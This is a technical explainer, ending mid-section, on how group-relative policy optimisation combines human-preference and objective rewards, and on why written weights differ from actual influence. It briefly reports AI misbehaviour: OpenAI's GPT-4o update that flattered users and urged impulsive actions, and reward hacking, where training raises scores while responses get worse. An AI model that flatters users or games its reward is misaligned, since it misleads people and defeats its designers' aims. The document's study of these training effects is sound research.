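# Weighting human-preference and objective-quality rewards in group-relative policy optimisation

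## The two kinds of reward and how group-relative training uses them

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training generative models, chiefly language models. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward. The algorithm then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics, and used it again for its reasoning model R1. To train for several qualities at once, a designer can give each quality its own reward, choose a weight for each reward, and add up the weighted rewards.

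OpenAI ran into this difficulty with ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's training rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules of conduct, and liked by users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had held flattery in check. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights or name the algorithm, and the same update changed the handling of memory and fresh data, so it is unclear how much the new reward contributed.

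Training without human-preference rewards has drawbacks too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained only with fixed rules for checking answers and formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was only 24.7%. R1's last round of training added rewards for helpfulness and safety. Over that round, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval responses, so the win rates reflect a model's preferences, used as a proxy for people's.

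### Preference rewards and objective rewards

A *preference reward* estimates how much people like a response. It can come from a model trained on human comparisons, from user reactions such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, or from a language model used in place of human judges. For images, it typically comes from a network trained on people's choices between two pictures generated from the same description.

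An *objective reward* is a score that a fixed procedure computes. For R1, DeepSeek compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions, ran its programs against test cases, and checked that its reasoning was between the required tags. An image generator can receive an objective reward when a text-recognition program reads the requested word on a shop sign in the image, or when an object detector finds the three apples the prompt asked for. "Objective" describes only the procedure, which can still consistently measure the wrong thing.

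Many scores fit both descriptions. BLEURT, a metric for generated text that Google researchers published in 2020, compares a sentence with a reference sentence and, like an objective measure, always gives the same pair the same score. But it is also a neural network fine-tuned on human quality ratings, so its score predicts how a person would rate the sentence. Rubric-based scores are also a mix of the two. A person writes a list of requirements, a language model checks which ones a response meets, and the total depends partly on facts and partly on how the model interprets the list.

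Some of DeepSeek's rewards have features of both kinds. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a learned reward model that also checks free-form answers against a reference solution, as an objective reward would. R1's training included a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward is calculated by counting words, but DeepSeek kept it for readers' benefit, even though it slightly lowered coding performance in a test on a smaller model. R1's reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, rather than by people.

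DeepSeek's method for building those comparisons addresses several problems with preference data. DeepSeek ran the judge on each pair four times and averaged the verdicts to reduce noise. It shuffled the order of the responses because judges favour a position. It kept only pairs with a clear margin, and it balanced the lengths of winners and losers so that the reward model would not learn to reward length. Flattery is harder to filter out because, as OpenAI found, users sometimes prefer the response that agrees with them.

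Objective rewards have other faults. DeepSeek regards rules as resistant to manipulation, and a rule that compares a final number with the correct one does leave little to exploit, but other rules leave more. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual of an open-source implementation, gives two short sample rules. The formatting rule gives full marks to a response that has the right tags in the right order, even if there is nothing between them. The correctness rule reads a boxed answer only as far as the first closing brace, so it marks a correct fraction in standard LaTeX notation as wrong. These are teaching examples, but a training run that used them would produce the same errors. Rules also have narrow coverage. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) argues that rules about accuracy and format miss contextual harms and offensive undertones, which is close to true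 by construction, because a rule scores only what somebody thought to write down.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to train after higher scores stop meaning better responses. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models on R1's reasoning tasks because it feared reward hacking. It also limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round, after seeing programming performance fall while the helpfulness reward rose.

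### What a preference score measures

Most preference rewards start from comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. In the form that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives, the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

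where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that about 73% of choices go to the better response, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. We therefore can't tell which response is better from a score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and subtracts their mean score, which removes the constant.

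The scale is a bigger problem. Bradley-Terry scores are in units of log-odds, so the gap between two scores measures how reliably one response beats the other, not how much better it is. Suppose two responses differ only by an ugly typo, and 95% of annotators pick the clean one. The gap is about three points. If two others differ by a factual error that most readers miss, and 60% pick the accurate one, the gap is only about 0.4 points, although the error may matter far more. Designers also don't necessarily require the reward model to keep to the log-odds scale. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Tripling all its scores would leave the ranking unchanged.

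An answer check returns 0 or 1. The comparison data do not determine how many points of preference a correct answer is worth, because nobody asked the annotators. Squashing the preference scores into the range from 0 to 1 does not determine it either, and it makes the otherwise harmless constant in those scores matter again. The function $\sigma$ maps scores of 0 and 1 to 0.50 and 0.73. It maps scores of 4 and 5, which describe the same preference, to 0.982 and 0.993, a gap about a twentieth as large.

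### One step of GRPO

The algorithm first samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt. DeepSeek used groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1; Hugging Face sets 8 by default. Each response then receives its rewards. With a preference reward $P_i$ and an objective reward $O_i$, the *weighted sum*, or linear scalarisation, is

$$R_i = w_P P_i + w_O O_i$$

The coefficients $w_P$ and $w_O$ are the written weights. The next step turns the total into an *advantage*, the number that decides how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages a response:

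$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, similar in size to the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which avoids the computation needed to train that network. If all responses earn the same total, the formula divides zero by zero, and the advantage is treated as zero. Implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

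Take four responses to a mathematics question, with invented scores and both weights set to 1.

| Response | Answer check | Preference score | Total | Advantage | Advantage with preference scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, curt | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.42 | −0.51 |
| B: correct, clear | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.26 | +1.01 |
| C: wrong, charming | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.21 | +0.89 |
| D: wrong, muddled | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.48 | −1.39 |

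The totals have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so response A gets an advantage of (1.2 − 1.0) / 0.47 = 0.42. Adding 5 to every preference score would raise the mean by 5 and leave all four advantages unchanged. Tripling the preference scores, however, would make training discourage the curt correct answer and reinforce the charming wrong one, even though the reward model still ranks the responses as before and the written weights are still 1 and 1.

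In the last step the algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$. It works on tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and gives token $t$ of response $i$ the value

$$J_{i,t}(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

The algorithm averages these values over the tokens in each response, then over the group and many prompts, and adjusts $\theta$ to increase the final average. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability for a token divided by the token's probability when it was sampled. Every token in a response has the same advantage.

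Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, Hugging Face's default, raising the probability of a token in a good response stops improving the objective once that probability has risen by 20%, and lowering the probability of a token in a bad response stops improving it once that probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping has an effect only if the algorithm takes more than one update step on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* took one, so the ratio of new to old probability was still 1 when the update was computed.

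The term $\beta D_{i,t}$ is the *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood before this training. For each token GRPO estimates the distance as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give to the token. The estimate is zero when the two agree and 0.19 when the trained model has doubled the probability. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 for R1. PPO-based training usually subtracts the penalty from the reward itself. GRPO keeps it outside, so it never enters the group's mean or standard deviation.

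Many recent projects, including *AgentMath*, drop the penalty, and Hugging Face sets $\beta$ to zero by default. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, so the policy (the model in training) must stay close to them, whereas a rule that checks answers is equally accurate everywhere. This justifies dropping the penalty only for the objective part of a mixed reward. A designer who adds a preference model to Hugging Face's trainer and keeps the default settings therefore has no protection against drift, even though the preference model makes that protection necessary.

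### Dropping the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also proposes a variant of the algorithm called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes two divisions, the one by the response's length and the one by the group's standard deviation, which leaves

$$A_i^{\mathrm{Dr}} = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

In the four-response example the advantages become +0.2, +0.6, −0.1 and −0.7.

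The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. With a 0/1 check and 16 responses, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87 under ordinary GRPO, while each of eight correct answers gets 1. Under Dr. GRPO, these advantages are 0.94 and 0.5. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers, so the model drifts towards writing them. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter than GRPO did while preserving accuracy. The experiment used only the 0/1 check as a reward, so it does not show which version works better with a mixture of rewards.

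The effect of the weights depends on the version of GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that ordinary GRPO advantages stay the same when all the rewards are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by a common positive factor. Only the ratio of the two weights therefore matters, so weights of 1 and 2 train the same model as weights of 10 and 20. In groups of two, the response with the higher total reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however close the totals, so changing a weight has an effect only if it changes which response has the higher total.

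In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, doubling both weights has, by contrast, the same effect as halving $\beta$, because the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. Dr. GRPO restores this link between the size of the weights and the strength of the penalty by not dividing by the standard deviation. Hugging Face warns that without this division, the size of each update depends on the raw scale of the rewards.

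### The weighted sum in use

Hugging Face's trainer accepts a list of reward functions, gives each a default weight of 1.0, adds the weighted rewards and normalises the total. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to four scores, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, with all weights at 1 and groups of four. Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. In the paper's smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70, while meaningfulness rose from 0.61 to 0.65. All four scores come from one network trained on human ratings, so the total combines only preference rewards and has no objective part. The same network also graded the results, so the gains show that training raised its scores but not whether people would notice an improvement.

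A formula can add the two kinds of reward even when they rarely apply to the same prompts. DeepSeek's formula for the last round of R1 training adds a reasoning reward, a general reward and the language reward. But the answer checks apply to reasoning prompts and the preference models to general ones, so a single group is rarely scored for both correctness and helpfulness. When a group has only one reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that reward's weight, and the balance between the two aims depends on how many prompts of each kind the designer puts into the training data.

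When both rewards score the same responses, the weights determine how much gain in one reward makes up for a loss in the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes where one reward can't be raised without lowering another. Among the four responses in the table, B and C form the front, because B is as correct as A and better liked, and C is at least as correct as D and better liked. The weighted sum ranks B above C when $w_O$ is greater than $0.3w_P$. For a trained model, each outcome is a pair of average rewards over many prompts, and a designer has to train models to learn which pairs are attainable.

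## Why the written weight differs from a reward's actual influence

Tripling the preference scores in the four-response example changed which answers training favoured, although both written weights stayed at 1. GRPO multiplies each reward by its weight, then uses only how much the result varies within the group. A heavily weighted reward can therefore have less influence than a lightly weighted one if its scores vary much less.

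### Spread counts as much as weight

A reward's *actual influence* is its correlation with the advantage across the responses in a group. A correlation of 1 means the advantage rises and falls exactly with the reward, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. A negative correlation means training tends to discourage responses that score high on that reward.

Call the rewards $X_1,\dots,X_K$ and their weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$. Within one group, let $s_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ and $r_{kj}$ its correlation with reward $j$. GRPO adds up the weighted rewards, subtracts the mean of the totals and divides by their standard deviation, $s_{\text{total}}$. Neither of the last two steps changes a correlation, so it is enough to correlate $X_k$ with the total. Their covariance is $w_k s_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j r_{kj} s_k s_j$. Dividing it by $s_k s_{\text{total}}$ gives

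$$\mathrm{Corr}(X_k, A) = \frac{w_k s_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j r_{kj} s_j}{s_{\text{total}}}$$

Theorem 1 of *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for the case in which every weight is 1. The proof extends easily to other weights, because multiplying a reward by $w_k$ multiplies its standard deviation by $w_k$. In words, *MO-GRPO* describes the correlation as the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total, which is exact only for uncorrelated rewards. It also assumes an infinitely large group. In a group of 8 or 16 responses, the formula still holds if we compute the standard deviations and correlations from those responses, but a reward's influence then changes from group to group while its written weight stays the same.

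If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5 and each has a weight of 1, their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+25} = 5.10$. Their influences are therefore 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. Ichihara and colleagues simulated this case with normally distributed rewards and found that the advantage depended almost entirely on the second reward. To give both rewards the same influence, 0.71 each, a designer would have to raise the first weight to 5.

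Correlation between the rewards can widen the gap. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, the influence of the first falls to (1 − 1.5)/4.80 = −0.10, so training works slightly against it despite its positive weight. With a correlation of +0.5, its influence would be 0.63, but most of that would come from the other reward, which tends to score the same responses highly.

Such differences in spread occur in practice. Ichihara and colleagues scored English–Japanese translations with BLEURT and with jReadability, which rates how easily a Japanese text reads. Both scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, yet across three models and four kinds of text the standard deviation of jReadability was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT. For Chinese they measured readability with TRank, whose standard deviation on literary, social-media and speech texts was 11 to 24 times that of BLEURT. These figures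 measure spread across translations of different source texts, so the spread within a GRPO group may differ. If the ratio within a group were 3 and the rewards were uncorrelated, equal weights would give readability an influence of 0.95 and BLEURT 0.32. Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them.

### When only one reward varies, its weight cancels

Suppose that every response in a group is correct, so that the objective reward is the same constant $c$ for all of them. Write $\bar P$ for the group's mean preference score and $s_P$ for its standard deviation. Then

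$$A_i = \frac{(w_P P_i + w_O c) - (w_P \bar P + w_O c)}{w_P s_P} = \frac{P_i - \bar P}{s_P}$$

The objective reward drops out in the subtraction, and the preference weight drops out in the division. Any positive weight gives the same advantages. Here are four correct answers, with $w_O = 1$:

| Response | Preference score | Total at $w_P = 1$ | Total at $w_P = 0.1$ | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
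| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.20 | +1.63 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | −0.82 |

The small constant $\epsilon$ that implementations add to the denominator has little effect. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, show that it turns the denominator of the last fraction into $s_P + \epsilon/w_P$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the preference weight in the example would have to fall to about 0.00016 to halve the advantages. At a weight of zero, they vanish. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.01 therefore leaves training in such a group far from what it would be without the preference reward.

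Gwak and Ritter derived this for a reward that looks too small to do harm. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on 30 competition problems, without using the reference answers. A response earned +1 if its final answer matched the group's most common answer and −1 otherwise. Responses in the majority also gained or lost up to 0.05 points, depending on a statistic of the model's own token probabilities. Neither reward involved human preference. The adjustment cannot raise a minority answer above a majority one. But when all eight responses agree, they all earn the same +1, which alone would provide no training signal. Only the adjustment then varies, and GRPO scales it up to advantages with a standard deviation of about 1.

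Average accuracy on four benchmarks ended about two points higher than with the agreement reward alone, so the scaling did not visibly reduce accuracy there. The comparison does not separate the effect of unanimous groups from that of the rest. Gwak and Ritter also point out that eight responses can agree on a wrong answer, and that the size of the parameter update depends on the gradients, the clipping and the KL penalty as well as the size of the advantage.

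### Very easy and very hard prompts

On a very easy prompt all the answers are correct, and the preference reward alone determines which ones GRPO reinforces. Many designers would be happy to use it to break ties, though perhaps not at full strength. If the prompt is so hard that all the answers are wrong, the model learns to write whichever wrong answer gets the highest preference reward.

The same effect occurs more weakly in groups that are almost unanimous. The table assumes 16 responses, a 0/1 answer check with weight 1, and an uncorrelated preference score with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.1.

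| Correct responses out of 16 | Standard deviation of the check | Influence of the check | Influence of the preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 2 or 14 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | none | 1.00 |

Groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong are common. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, eight independent responses are all correct in 43% of groups. If it answers correctly 5% of the time, they are all wrong in 66% of groups. With 16 responses, these figures fall to 19% and 44%. As training makes the model more accurate, more groups are entirely correct, and the preference reward gains influence even though its weight stays the same.

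Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse an auxiliary reward that is either earned or not, such as a bonus for brevity. If no response in a group of $n$ is correct and $K$ of them are short, each short one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$. If only one of eight wrong answers is short, its advantage is 2.65, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.001. In some of their training runs, a smaller weight only delayed a collapse in accuracy, and they attribute this to the same effect.

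GRPO cancels any multiplier shared by all the responses to a prompt. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cancellation for a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct response in a group by $1+C$. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it for KAPPO, which scales 0/1 rewards by a factor that depends on the prompt. Under ordinary GRPO, doubling every reward on medical questions to give them more weight therefore has no effect.

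### What Dr. GRPO changes

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage in a group of correct answers is $w_P(P_i - \bar P)$, which still scales with the preference weight. The four responses in the first table get +1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5 at a preference weight of 1, and a tenth of those values at a weight of 0.1. In a group where half the answers are correct, the answer check alone gives advantages of ±0.5, so a small preference weight does make the all-correct group count for less. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* notes that KAPPO's multipliers also keep their effect if GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division.

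*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a 0/1 check with no second reward, the update from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards under GRPO and to the square of that standard deviation under Dr. GRPO, apart from a factor common to both. Both updates are zero when all responses pass or all fail. If a preference reward is added, the advantages in such a group are no longer all zero. Their standard deviation is 1 under GRPO and $w_P s_P$ under Dr. GRPO, which is the preference reward's weight times its standard deviation within the group.

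Within a single group, Dr. GRPO does not change the balance between the rewards, so a reward with five times the spread of another still dominates it. Dividing all the advantages by the same number does not affect how strongly they correlate with each reward, and Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlations for GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues also computed how small an auxiliary weight must be for a very simple policy to settle on the main task. One action always earns the auxiliary reward, another earns the main reward with some probability, a third earns nothing, and no response can earn both rewards. Under Dr. GRPO, the auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the main weight, must stay below that success probability. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the limit at a success probability of 0.7 is 0.88, which is higher than Dr. GRPO's. At 0.3, the limit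 is 0.21 if the policy starts out strongly favouring the main task, but if it starts out favouring the auxiliary action, even a weight of one thousandth is too large. Language models may behave differently from this three-action policy, but the result fits the algebra, in which GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes harm on hard prompts.

Experiments with language models give conflicting results on whether to drop the division by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a learned score as true quality plus noise. If the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division magnifies it into advantages of ordinary size. With a Bradley-Terry style reward on prompts that have no checkable answer, training without the division gave more varied responses and higher win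 rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use language models as judges. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference.

*GDPO* (2026) found the opposite when training a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Without the division, the format reward never improved, and none of the model's outputs on the test benchmark had the right format, compared with 76.33% under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy was 29.26%, compared with 30.18%. These figures are means over five runs. *GDPO* attributes the results to unstable training. Both rewards were objective, so the experiment does not show how a noisy preference score would have fared, but it is good evidence that removing the division can prevent one of the rewards from improving at all.

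### A group in which both rewards vary

When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the weight matters and can decide which answer ranks first. In this example, the objective weight is 1 and the preference scores favour the wrong answers.

| Response | Answer check | Preference score | Total at $w_P = 0.5$ | Advantage | Total at $w_P = 0.1$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | +0.24 | 1.02 | +1.08 |
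| B | 0 | 3.0 | 1.50 | +1.54 | 0.30 | −0.79 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.89 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| D | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.89 | 0.15 | −1.18 |

At a preference weight of 0.5, the wrong answer B gets by far the largest advantage, and training discourages the correct answer C as strongly as the wrong answer D. At 0.1, the two correct answers get the largest advantages.

The influence formula shows that a reward with a positive written weight can have a negative influence. In this group, the check has a standard deviation of 0.5, the preference score has one of 1.34, and their correlation is −0.90. At $w_P = 0.5$ the check has twice the written weight of the preference score, but its influence is −0.32 and the preference score's is 0.71, so on balance the update favours wrong answers. At $w_P = 0.1$ the influences are 0.99 for the check and −0.82 for the preference score. The preference score still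 has a positive weight, but the update discourages well-liked answers because in this group they are wrong.

A wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one if the preference weight, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest preference scores, stays below the objective weight. Here the gap is 3.5, so any preference weight below 0.286 is safe. However, many reward models have no fixed range, and a single unusually high score in a later group can make a previously safe weight too large. The limit also does not help when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because the preference weight then cancels out, however small it is.

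### Reward gain: how clearly a judge separates good from bad

A score can vary widely and drive the advantage without tracking what the designer wanted. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study this problem for rubrics, where a judge model scores each response on a list of criteria. Their score is the log-probability that the judge answers "Yes, the response meets this criterion" minus the log-probability of "No". They call the gap between the judge's average score for responses that really meet criterion $k$ and its average for those that do not the *reward gain*, $\Delta_k$. The score of response $i$ is then

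$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail it, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the judge's deviation from its own average. Meeting a criterion with written weight $w_k$ therefore raises the total by $w_k\Delta_k$ on average.

The gains differ considerably between criteria. Fan and colleagues measured them on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion, using the small open model Mistral-7B as judge. The mean gain was 22, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If two criteria had equal weights, but the first had a gain one standard deviation above the mean and the second one standard deviation below, the first would count about two and a half times as much as the second.

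PointRubric gives "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1. In another test, Fan and colleagues ranked responses by their true total under these weights, then tried to recover that ranking from the judge's scores. Although the official weights define the correct ranking, using them gave fewer perfectly ranked groups than equal weights in four of ten settings and the same number in two.

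To see where rankings go wrong, they split the difference in reward between two responses $i$ and $j$ into three parts. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, $S_i$ the number that response $i$ meets, and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain,

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

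The first part favours the response that meets more criteria. The second comes from uneven gains and can favour either response, and the third is the judge's noise. Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 5. Response $i$ meets the last two, and response $j$ meets only the first. The first part is 15/3 = 5 in favour of $i$, but the second is −10, so $j$ scores 5 points higher before noise. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better response, and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

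Giving every criterion the same gain, the obvious repair, made the judge's rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels to subtract $a_k$ from each score and divide by $\Delta_k$. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, and from 84.89% to 79.14% with the larger Qwen3.6-27B as judge. They attribute the drop to noise, which the division also magnifies. A deviation of 4 points is small on a criterion with a gain of 30, but on one with a gain of 5 it is 80% of the difference between meeting the criterion and failing it. The division therefore gives more influence to criteria on which the judge can barely tell good from bad.

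Some of the loss may have arisen because Fan and colleagues estimated each gain from the few responses in a single group, and such an estimate can be close to zero by chance. The result is also not direct evidence against standardising each reward before adding. Standardisation divides by the whole spread, including noise, so it does not inflate a noisy criterion with a small gain in the same way.

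Their own remedy, *dual-center clipping*, leaves the gains uneven but limits the influence of any one score. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores across all responses and criteria, sorts them, and splits them into a low and a high cluster at the point where the scores lie closest to their cluster's median. It then raises scores below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers scores above the high cluster's median to that median, and averages each response's scores across criteria. Each criterion can then contribute to the difference between two responses at most the distance between the two medians divided by the number of criteria.

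On PointRubric, clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B and from 84.89% to 85.37% with Qwen3.6-27B. The largest improvement, from 36.99% to 42.12%, was with the Qwen judge on a second dataset whose labels came from a model's review. Most of the benefit seems to come from clipping high scores. Clipping only those scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends.

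The method needs many scores on a common scale. A rubric provides them, but an answer check combined with a preference model does not. If the method were applied to just the four preference scores in the last table, it would put B's score of 3 in its own cluster and leave it unchanged, and the wrong answer would still rank first at a weight of 0.5.

Fan and colleagues also used the clipped scores as a GRPO reward. They trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, with eight responses per prompt and Qwen3.6-27B as judge. On WritingBench, a benchmark that scores texts from 10 to 100, the untrained model scored 43.32. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.83 and training on clipped scores raised it to 52.24, averaged over three runs each. The difference between the two is large compared with the modest gains in ranking accuracy. One possible reason is that GRPO uses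 the distances between rewards as well as their order, so an extreme score inflates the standard deviation and shrinks the advantages of all the other responses. A critic model graded the texts, so it is unknown whether human readers would prefer them.

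## Normalising each reward before applying the weights

In ordinary GRPO, a reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. Standardising each reward within the group before weighting and adding removes the effect of that spread. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as MO-GRPO. *GDPO*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA, proposes nearly the same calculation with one more step at the end. Ichihara and colleagues cite an earlier use of rescaling, a 2016 method that normalised the targets of value learning so that one algorithm could handle rewards of very different sizes.

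### The calculation

Let $X_{ik}$ be the score of response $i$ on reward $k$, and let $\bar X_k$ and $s_k$ be that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group. The first two steps are

$$z_{ik} = \frac{X_{ik}-\bar X_k}{s_k}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k z_{ik}$$

MO-GRPO stops here and uses $S_i$ as the advantage, with every weight set to 1. Ichihara and colleagues leave a weighted version to future work. GDPO includes the weights, then standardises the sums over the whole batch, meaning all the responses to all the prompts in one training step:

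$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)+\epsilon}$$

The standardised scores in each group average zero, so the batch mean is also zero. The last step therefore only divides every advantage by the same number. This division stops the updates from growing as the designer adds rewards. With weights of 1, the sum of two uncorrelated standardised rewards has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the sum of four has one of 2. *GDPO* reports that some training runs without this step failed to converge.

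Here are the four answers to a mathematics question again, with both weights at 1. The last column leaves out the batch step.

| Response | Answer check | Preference score | Ordinary GRPO | Standardised check | Standardised preference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, curt | 1 | 0.2 | +0.42 | +1.00 | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| B: correct, clear | 1 | 0.6 | +1.26 | +1.00 | +0.37 | +1.37 |
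| C: wrong, charming | 0 | 0.9 | −0.21 | −1.00 | +1.46 | +0.46 |
| D: wrong, muddled | 0 | 0.3 | −1.48 | −1.00 | −0.73 | −1.73 |

Tripling the preference scores no longer changes anything, because it triples their standard deviation too. But in this group, normalisation makes training reinforce the charming wrong answer and slightly discourage the curt correct one. Ordinary GRPO happened to favour correctness because the check had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the raw preference scores had one of 0.27. Normalisation removes that difference, so a designer who wants correctness to come first has to give it a larger weight. At a preference weight of 0.5, the sums are +0.45 and +1.18 for the correct answers and −0.27 and −1.37 for the wrong ones.

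Within a single group, the new calculation is still a weighted sum of the raw rewards, with $w_k/s_k$ in place of $w_k$. The algorithm recomputes these weights for every group, so the number of preference points needed to offset a wrong answer changes from prompt to prompt.

### What the weights now control

Every standardised reward has a standard deviation of 1, so the standard deviations drop out of the influence formula. For uncorrelated rewards it becomes

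$$\mathrm{Corr}(X_k, A) = \frac{w_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

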